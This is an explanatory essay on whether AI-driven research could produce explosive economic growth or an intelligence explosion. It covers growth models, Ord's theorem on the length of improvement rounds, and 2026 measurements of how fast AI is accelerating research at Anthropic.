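In their simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work everywhere else. The model reaches a singularity within six years. On the values above, software contributes 1 to the sum, which is exactly the threshold, and everything else adds about 0.33. If AI did 5 per cent of the work everywhere, including software, the sum would be only 0.38.

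The 0.33 contributed by the rest of the economy also lowers the threshold for software's r from 1 to about 0.67. Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 is well above this threshold, although the range around that estimate includes values below 0.67.

### Where the low thresholds could go wrong

These results use the Cobb-Douglas form, so more AI labour on the automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of people on the others. Under that assumption, automating 13 per cent of research tasks leads to a singularity. If the tasks must instead be done in fixed proportions, unlimited AI labour on the same 13 per cent gives a one-off increase in research speed of at most 15 per cent. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the limit is 32 per cent.

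Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important. With these bottlenecks, an economy could satisfy the condition at first but then stop satisfying it as AI labour became abundant.

Even in the simulation where software research is fully automated, an elasticity below 1 would make the contribution from automating 5 per cent of other work shrink towards zero as AI labour multiplied. Only the contribution from software would remain, and with β at 1 that gives steady exponential growth. A singularity would require AI to keep taking over more of the other work, as in the version of the model where automation advances fast enough to overcome the bottlenecks.

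Forecasts that give bottlenecks more weight are much lower. Coey reports that Jones and Tonetti's model suggests output will be only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

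The other crucial assumption is that chip research will keep producing such large gains. The β of 0.2 comes from several decades of rapid progress. Trammell and Korinek point out that treating it as the return to chip research alone ignores what chipmakers gained from other industries. If better materials, lasers and chemicals contributed to that progress, automating chip research alone would achieve less than the model implies. Those technologies could still contribute if AI improved them too, but that would require automation across many more fields.

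The earlier adjustment for human thinking also raises the thresholds. If research equipment accounts for 40 per cent of the inputs to chip research, automating human work has only 60 per cent of the effect in the table. The threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent for chip research alone, and from 13 to 18 per cent for equal automation everywhere. If chips had the same β as software, the threshold for equal automation everywhere would be 28 per cent, and AI would have to automate half of software and chip research if it automated nothing else.

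Forethought estimates that current chip technology could improve by only about two orders of magnitude, or fewer than seven doublings, which a rapid explosion would soon use up. An improvement of six orders of magnitude would approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that conventional computation requires. Past progress on chips is good evidence that AI could speed up the next few doublings, but much weaker evidence about a completely different technology.

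### Paying for the expansion

The world's computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues. Companies have financed this growth largely by devoting a larger share of the economy's resources to AI, rather than waiting for AI to raise output. As long as they can keep increasing that share, computing power can grow much faster than the economy.

But this cannot go on indefinitely. Trammell and Korinek note that spending on information-processing equipment was about $0.5 trillion in 2024, or less than 2 per cent of American output. Doubling that share six times would take it above 100 per cent. Once the share stopped rising, spending could grow only as fast as output, although each dollar would still buy more computing power if chips improved.

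The economic loop can therefore be too slow to support an early explosion even if it is strong enough in the long run. A company has to build its computers before they can raise output, and investors have to believe that the extra output will repay them. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that much larger investments than companies were making are justified in GATE, a model of AI and the economy. Automation also produces surges in growth in the model more easily than Potlogea and Ho had expected. This supports the view that investment could pay off, but it doesn't guarantee that investors will provide the money.

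Households might also save less as they became richer, leaving less to invest. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people value future consumption, saving would not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating, because machines that can do all kinds of work would earn very high returns.

### Land, energy and construction

An economy cannot produce more land, and this limit can prevent a singularity while still allowing very fast growth. Trammell and Korinek examine a case in which machines can do all human work, and land and natural resources receive 5 per cent of income. If technology improves at a constant rate, output also grows at a constant exponential rate, so there is no singularity. But because capital's share of income has risen from 33 to 95 per cent, each percentage point of technological progress brings growth of 20 per cent a year, compared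 with 1.5 per cent before.

This result assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce resources by using them more efficiently. If some resource were strictly necessary, it would eventually stop output from growing, and its owners would receive almost all income. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this soon, because resource owners receive less than 5 per cent of income and their share is not clearly rising. The rare-earth metals in electronics are also widespread in the Earth's crust, although extracting them from low concentrations takes energy.

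Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that built-up areas could expand almost a hundredfold before they covered all habitable land. At 30 per cent growth a year, output would rise a hundredfold in less than 18 years. These limits therefore leave room for explosive growth, but not for much of it unless the economy also produces more from the same land and energy. People would probably object to the spread of cities long before it reached the land limit.

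Construction takes time even where land and energy are plentiful. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by assuming that investment responds gradually to changes in output. If the economy would otherwise grow at 30 per cent a year, their threshold for explosive growth, an average delay of about three years and four months reduces the rate to 18.5 per cent. They consider a reduction of this size small compared with the other uncertainties, although here it leaves growth well below the threshold.

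The same delay has a larger effect on faster growth. An economy that would otherwise grow at 100 per cent a year would grow at only about 42 per cent. Better technology would still raise the growth rate, but by much less than if new factories appeared immediately. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as evidence that capital can expand quickly. Its economy has sustained growth of around 10 per cent a year and briefly reached 15 per cent. World growth of 30 per cent would be twice that peak, though AI would help with the construction.

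Physical work might also take much longer to automate than office work. If AI raised output ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average about 12 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think such a long delay is implausible. They also argue that growth would be uneven, because automating the last few tasks removes the remaining bottlenecks and produces the largest gains. Even a slow transition could therefore end in a short period of explosive growth.

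Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to explosive growth in all.

| Chance that the objection alone prevents explosive growth | Objections |
|---|---|
| 10 to 33% | Regulation; scarce inputs such as land, energy and capital; slow automation; AI systems that companies cannot trust to do as intended; economic statistics that miss the growth |
| 1 to 10% | Research that is harder than expected; people's preference for human services; the lack of acceleration after earlier inventions; fundamental physical limits |

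For scarce inputs, they also consider how often new bottlenecks have appeared in history. After farming began, economic growth accelerated about 30-fold before population growth became a limit. If one bottleneck appears per 30-fold acceleration, there is about a 40 per cent chance of meeting another before growth becomes ten times as fast. They settle on a lower figure, partly because existing estimates of returns to scale are well above the 0.68 their model requires. They also think a rapidly growing artificial workforce could still produce explosive growth for some time.

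Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (a 33 to 66 per cent chance) if AI can do nearly all human work. Taking the middle of the range for each objection and treating the objections as independent would give only about 24 per cent, but they argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if AI systems are good at finding substitutes for scarce inputs, they will probably also be good at speeding up construction and automating difficult tasks.

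## The time each round of improvement takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain in A immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Real AI development comes in rounds. Researchers find better methods, use them to train a new model, and only then have a better system for research. In August 2026, Toby Ord's paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* showed that this difference determines whether a singularity is possible.

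In the smooth equation, the technology with p = 2 that initially grows at 35 per cent a year reaches infinity after 2.86 years. If its gains instead take effect only once a year, A rises by 0.35 × A² at the end of each year. A is then 3.4 after three years, 26 after five, 25,000 after seven and 224 million after eight. This growth is far faster than any exponential, but A is finite on every date, even with a larger exponent, because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each added a finite amount.

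### Ord's theorem

Ord calls the time that one complete round takes the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. A singularity becomes possible if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ be the gains they bring. A has a finite-time singularity exactly when

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

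ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

In words, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and together they must carry A past every finite level.

If the round times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never rises by more than that total, however many rounds there are. If the round times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and A passes every finite level before then.

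It is not enough for the rounds to shrink towards zero. In each row of the table, the first round takes two years.

| Length of later rounds | Rounds finished in ten years | Time for infinitely many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 years | 5 | infinite |
| 2 years divided by the round's number (1 year, 8 months, 6 months, …) | 82 | infinite |
| 10 per cent shorter each time | 6 | 20 years |
| Half as long each time | infinitely many | 4 years |
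| Half as long each time, but never under a month | 78 | infinite |

After ten years, a round takes about nine days in the loop that has finished 82 rounds and about a year in the loop whose rounds shrink by 10 per cent each time, but only the second loop is heading for a singularity.

A loop whose rounds shrink too slowly has no singularity, however large the gain from each round. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n as long as the first, and each round multiplies A by 2 to the power A. If A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, A has 620 digits after four rounds, or 25 months, but there is no singularity. In another example, the rounds shrink very slightly faster (round n takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first), and round n adds only 1/n to A. This loop reaches a singularity after about 101 years, but in its first 13 years it completes more than half a million rounds and A rises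 by only about 14. Anyone living through both would care much more about the first, so the theorem is a poor guide to how dramatic progress would be.

### Solomonoff's shortening rounds

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an early model in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. In Ord's simplified version, AIs design the chips they run on, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third takes 6 months. Infinitely many doublings take 4 years in total, at which point the model has a singularity.

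Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After four years, when the original model reaches infinity, the chips are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 262,000 times as fast, and their speed keeps growing about 4,000-fold a year. Growth is then exponential, with a doubling time of one month, compared with 24 months for the first doubling.

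In Solomonoff's model, progress accelerates because the number of machines grows, not because they think faster. He assumed that human computer scientists halved the cost of computing every four years, and that adding an equally large community of artificial ones would cut this to two years. Society would keep spending on more artificial researchers, whose work would make the next ones cheaper. He calculated that the model would reach infinity after 4.6, 11.1 or 21.5 years, depending on spending. The slowest case assumed a hundredth of the spending of the fastest but took less than five times as long.

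Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down. He expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold over the 11 years of his middle case. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He also assumed that a given number of researchers would always achieve the same percentage improvement, so β was zero.

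If every new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, speed rises exponentially with knowledge. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), thought this too optimistic because discoveries often make earlier ones obsolete, so he looked for a weaker assumption. He found that a singularity still occurs if computers do the research and their total power rises with the square of knowledge. If power rises only in proportion to knowledge, both grow exponentially over time.

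The same contrast appears when improvement comes in rounds. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many rounds take about 3.3 years in total. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and so on, and the total time is infinite.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

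Growth can outpace every exponential without reaching a singularity even in a smooth equation, as long as the equation is not limited to powers of A. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. The growth rate is log A, which rises for as long as A does. If A starts at 10 and t is in years, A is about 520 after one year and 24 million after two, and it has 21 digits after three. But it is finite on every date.

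An equation of the form dA/dt = f(A) has a singularity if A reaches infinity in a finite time. The integral of 1/f(A) gives this time by adding up how long A takes for each small step. It is finite when f(A) is A² and infinite when f(A) is A log A. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already found growth without a singularity by multiplying A by 1 + log A, and noticed that squaring 1 + log A brings the singularity back.

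Ord suggests that a growth rate of A log A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others produce more to learn from. Each researcher's contribution might then rise with the logarithm of their number. In smooth equations, this middle ground between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push growth out of it. When improvement comes in rounds that have a minimum length, all super-exponential growth falls in this middle ground.

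A rising growth rate therefore does not show that a singularity is coming. Suppose that some measure of AI grows at 10 per cent a month, then 20 per cent, then 30 per cent. If the pattern continues, with t in months,

A = e^(0.05t²)

A rises about 1,300-fold in the first year and about 3 trillion-fold in two years, but never becomes infinite. Under the power-law equation, the inverse of the growth rate falls by the same amount each month, so a rate that doubles from 10 to 20 per cent in one month becomes infinite a month later. A third reading of 30 per cent is therefore evidence against the power law, provided the measurements are accurate enough.

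*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes estimating the feedback exponent from records companies already keep, such as computing power, electricity use and test scores. An exponent above 1 over some range is evidence that progress is accelerating there, but Ord's result implies that whether there is a singularity depends on how the process behaves over the whole range, including levels nobody has reached.

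When gains arrive in rounds rather than continuously, r still determines whether progress accelerates, but the generation time determines whether that acceleration can end in a singularity. In the earlier case of AI researchers with λ at 1 and β at 0.8, efficiency first doubles in 12 months and the continuous model reaches infinity after about 93 months. If the gains instead take effect every three months, efficiency at 93 months is about 9,400 times its starting level. By then it is roughly doubling every round, and the percentage gain is still growing from one round to the next. With β above 1, the percentage gains would shrink from round to round.

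### How the measure changes the curve

The same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with chess ratings. Ord points out that a singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a measure A passes every finite level before some date, so does log A, and so does any other measure that goes to infinity exactly when A does.

But one measure can go to infinity while another stays finite. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake on 10 per cent of its tasks, and this rate falls by two percentage points every month.

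| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The time between failures, a standard engineering measure, follows a hyperbola to a singularity in month five, but the same progress measured by reliability follows a straight line to 100 per cent. Perfect reliability may be hard to reach, but it does not require infinitely many calculations or break any physical law.

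METR measures the length of task that AI completes half the time, which behaves somewhat like the time between failures. If this length became infinite, AI could do the kinds of work in METR's tests however long the task. Ord notes that such a system might still be uncreative or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Other systems might also do harder tasks of the same kind with much less computing power. Being able to complete longer tasks does not by itself shorten the next round of AI development.

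Efficiency could likewise go to infinity while AI stayed weak at the kinds of work that nobody can score automatically.

### How short a round could become

Ord considers it highly unlikely that the generation time can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can already redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but such gains probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better methods for the main phase of training take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Experiments also need time to run, and new chip factories take years to build.

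The research group Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because longer runs make little economic sense. Companies would reach that length in about 2027 if the trend continued. Building a model also takes longer overall than it used to. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* attributes this partly to companies now having to buy tens of thousands of chips, where they used to rent small amounts of computing power.

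Companies partly choose these durations. A company that waits can train with better chips and algorithms, so a shorter run that starts later eventually overtakes a very long one. *The longest training run* calculates that if only hardware improves, a run can be worth continuing for up to 3.55 years. If software is also improving and investment is growing, the limit falls to about two and a half months. Faster progress thus gives companies a reason to shorten their runs.

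Eth and Davidson use this argument to answer the objection that training takes too long for a software-driven explosion. They imagine that training initially takes two months and that better algorithms then make it 30 times as efficient. A company could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. If every run were a third as long as the last, infinitely many runs would fit into three months. Eth and Davidson also say that run times could approach zero as long as each run is somewhat faster than the last. That is not enough for a singularity, because the speedups could shrink too quickly. They do not predict that such improvements would continue forever. They conclude that training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they regard the question as open.

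Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay caused by retraining. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, doubling the pace also requires halving the training time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency, so the number rises to six. This assumes that the company can split the training work among its computers well enough to finish it sooner.

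Retraining delays an explosion much more if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, software goes to infinity in 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the first training run takes 30 days, and 16 months if it takes 100 days. Forethought concludes that if training still takes about three months when an explosion begins, the explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months unless improvements that need no retraining are large.

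Neither calculation includes a minimum training time, so both can still reach infinity. Cutting a three-month training run to one day by this method would use up a 90-fold gain in efficiency, which seems feasible if software can improve by many orders of magnitude. Cutting the rest of the round to a day might be harder, because people or machines still have to run the experiments and check the new model.

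### A loop with a fixed delay

Burtsev, writing in September 2026, includes a delay in the reproduction-number model, the one that tests whether small gains in AI's research ability amplify or fade. The delay, τ, is the time before an improvement returns as higher research productivity. It does not affect the reproduction number, R, so a slow loop can still amplify. But it limits the pace. If R is above 1, the effect of a small gain can grow at a rate of at most

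ln R / τ

however much research the company does. With a delay of half a year and R at 2, the effect can double every six months at best. With R at 1.2, it needs at least 1.9 years to double.

Burtsev and Ord therefore agree that faster research cannot speed up the loop indefinitely unless the rounds also get shorter. Burtsev tests whether small gains amplify at the current level of capability, while Ord tests what happens over infinitely many rounds, so a loop can pass Burtsev's test and fail Ord's.

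Burtsev simulates four strengths of feedback, all with a half-year delay and the same ceiling on capability. Burtsev places broadly capable AI halfway to the ceiling and far more capable AI 80 per cent of the way there. The peak values of R in the table follow from Burtsev's formula.

| Highest value of R | Time to broadly capable AI | Further time to far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 years | 72 years |
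| 0.18 | 21.4 years | 52.8 years |
| 1.06 | 12.9 years | 11.8 years |
| 2.1 | 8.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 5.3 | 4.5 years | 0.45 years |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, since Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and had no direct measurements of feedback strength. The table shows that feedback too weak to amplify can still save decades. In the last row, the final stage takes less than the half-year delay, so AI passes from one level to the other in less than one round. A minimum generation time rules out a singularity, but it does not guarantee people several rounds of warning between one level and the next.

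Companies also learn from one another, so improvements can amplify across a group even when no company could sustain this alone. Suppose three companies each have an R of 0.6 on their own and gain 0.25 from each of the other two. R for the group is then 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.1, which is enough for improvements to amplify. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, companies that share ideas freely take 2.8 years to go from broadly capable to far more capable AI. More secretive companies take 6.1 years, even though they put in more effort and have a shorter delay.

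### Ceilings and phases

Capability may also have a ceiling, and Ord argues that an explosion could stop well short of perfect intelligence. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, and could not predict every chaotic system. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than other algorithms running on the same chips. Training data omits much of what people know but never write down. Progress might also stall because of some weakness in the system that started it, or because the system becomes too complex to improve. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels of capability.

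Combining a ceiling with a minimum generation time, Ord describes a plausible explosion in four phases.

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster pace.
4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

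The third phase is exponential only if every round improves capability by the same percentage. If each round adds the same absolute amount, growth in that phase is linear. If the percentage gain keeps rising, growth continues to accelerate until the ceiling takes effect.

A model with a singularity could describe the second phase well and then fail abruptly. If the first round takes six months and each later one is 10 per cent shorter, the singularity comes after five years. But if no round can take less than three months, the rounds stop shrinking after about two years and seven months. If the minimum is one month, they stop shrinking after about four years and three months. For the first two years and seven months, the observed round times would be the same with either minimum or with none.

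## How strong the feedback is at AI companies now

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so a core loop of some strength already exists. Several groups tried to measure it during 2026. Their results are easy to misread because AI can help with research without speeding up progress. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as AI makes researchers more productive, progress continues at the same rate. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI, such as a larger budget. Even when AI is the cause, the speedup sustains itself only if each gain in capability makes the next one come sooner while staff and computing power stay fixed.

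### A threshold of 15 per cent per point

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help research before progress accelerated by itself. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress accelerates if the product of three factors is above 1.

- *The return to research* is r, estimated by simple division. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments, so the authors set r to 1.
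- *The response of capabilities to efficiency* comes from past models. Each doubling of training compute went with about 4.5 more points on the index, and the authors assume that a doubling of efficiency is worth the same.
- *The response of research effort to capabilities* is how much more research a company gets done when its model is one point better. Almost no evidence on this exists, so the authors asked how large it would have to be.

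If the return to research is 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to keep the growth rate steady. Spread over 4.5 points, that means research effort has to rise by about 15 per cent per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

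The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI had made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 per cent a point. At the threshold rate, 16 points would have made research almost 12 times as productive.

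Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and some of its errors work in opposite directions. Employees reported the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, while research effort includes computing power for experiments. If labour makes up a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by only 59 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

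But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. According to the paper, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The most recent points may therefore have been worth more than 9 per cent each.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that rate differ widely. In the table, research effort always triples every year, and only the growth rate of efficiency varies. The growth rates come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

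| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | Pretraining, at the scale of the largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold a year | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5-fold a year | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold a year | All stages of development | 7% |

Under the last estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough for progress to accelerate by itself. The conclusion that this is not yet happening is therefore fragile, even if the survey is accurate.

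Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the missing factor, which is to ask how many extra copies of an AI researcher would be as useful as a better one. This gives a more cautious answer. An older study by Villalobos and Atkinson implies that one more point on the index is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. The effect on all research is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running the AI researchers. At 30 per cent, the share would have to be just over half to reach the threshold, and at 15 per cent even the whole budget would fall slightly short.

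No company has published that share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the proportion of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since the proportion cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have been below 1 per cent at the start of the year. The feedback through AI labour was therefore probably very weak until recently. A company that uses a growing share of its compute to run AI researchers strengthens this feedback even if the models stay the same.

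### Estimates of how much AI helps

The fourfold gain is one of many conflicting estimates. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one, since a model can easily write long-winded code.

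Surveys also have problems. The fourfold figure was the median answer of 130 Anthropic employees in March 2026, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic itself thinks the true number is a bit lower. METR (2026) criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample, coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own research had also shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In its broader survey of technical workers, the reported gains were between 1.4-fold and twofold.

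A randomised trial would normally settle such a question, but developers now dislike working without AI so much that it distorts the trials. One developer in a study by METR (2026) admitted to holding back tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, for fear of having to do them by hand. If participants leave out the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will underestimate its benefits.

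*My picture of the present in AI*, which predates Claude Mythos Preview, gives an outside estimate much lower than those in the companies' surveys. It estimates that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later. These estimates vary widely, but almost all are above 1, and the later ones tend to be higher.

Tests of research ability support the same conclusion. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of its human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. This is some evidence of research judgement, the ability that critics most often say AI lacks. But making a good decision at one point in a project is easier than running the whole project. When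 Trehan and Chopra had AI systems attempt whole research projects, they found that the systems had weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

AI working alone may also run out of improvements sooner than AI working with people. Cunningham and colleagues report that researchers have often seen AI systems make quick gains and then stall when optimising an algorithm. If so, a test in which AI beats people over 40 hours may be a poor guide to how they would compare over a year of research.

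### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers at a company could become much more productive without progress speeding up, so the pace of progress has to be measured separately. The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It examined benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on training compute and staffing, and it interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

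Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could refuse requests and redact anything that was not public. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

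The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

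*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying trend, could explain the data from public models alone. Including unreleased internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was and the estimate of 1.9 too high. Another is that other companies had tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic had. The index covers tasks with clear answers, and progress may have been slower on work that is harder to score.

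METR is less certain about the cause of the acceleration than about its pace. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's employees disagreed among themselves. AI systems had not yet independently carried out any major, high-impact part of model training. METR also thought that other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Epoch AI had found that an earlier acceleration in its index roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. A new method like this can speed up progress for a while, whether humans or AI systems discover it.

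Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

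Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met this definition. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A company can meet the definition without self-sustaining acceleration, because the definition does not require the pace to keep rising.

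### Staff, computing power and money

If Anthropic had hired much faster, AI would explain less of the change. Cotra assumes that the human workforce has kept growing at about its old rate, in which case hiring explains little of it. METR was also confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to be the cause.

That leaves computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computers, since they now have more ideas to test. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

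software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where compute means computing power for research. If AI doubles the researchers' output and the company doubles their computing power to match, software progress doubles. With the same AI and no extra computers, it would be only 1.46 times as fast. AI therefore accounts for 55 per cent of the combined effect. Applied to METR's 80 per cent, this leaves 44 per cent of the acceleration for AI itself.

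The argument assumes that Anthropic expanded its research computing in step with AI's help. Tadepalli infers this from the company's incentives, but extra computers may have been hard to get, or more valuable for serving customers. If the expansion was smaller, AI accounts for more of the acceleration. Either way, the part of the acceleration that depends on buying more computers is not self-sustaining.

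Cotra uses the same model to work out what METR's finding implies about researchers. If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, she reasons, it must have sped up researchers by far more. Capabilities grow through both better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. Researchers also need experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra arrives at roughly a tenfold gain in labour, and compares it with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff put the gain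 at about twelvefold.

Two problems weaken the agreement as evidence. METR gave the polls limited weight because people had answered them without much thought. Cotra's squaring step depends on experimental compute continuing to grow at its old rate, which Tadepalli disputes. If experimental compute rose in line with labour, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take a 2.5-fold gain in labour rather than a sixfold one.

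More money for computers could also explain part of the change. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

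Revenue partly depends on AI progress, because customers pay more for better models. Cunningham and colleagues say this feedback is self-evidently already at work in individual companies, and could speed up AI even if it has little effect on the wider economy. But much of AI companies' money so far has come from investors who expect later profits.

### Why a doubled pace leaves the question open

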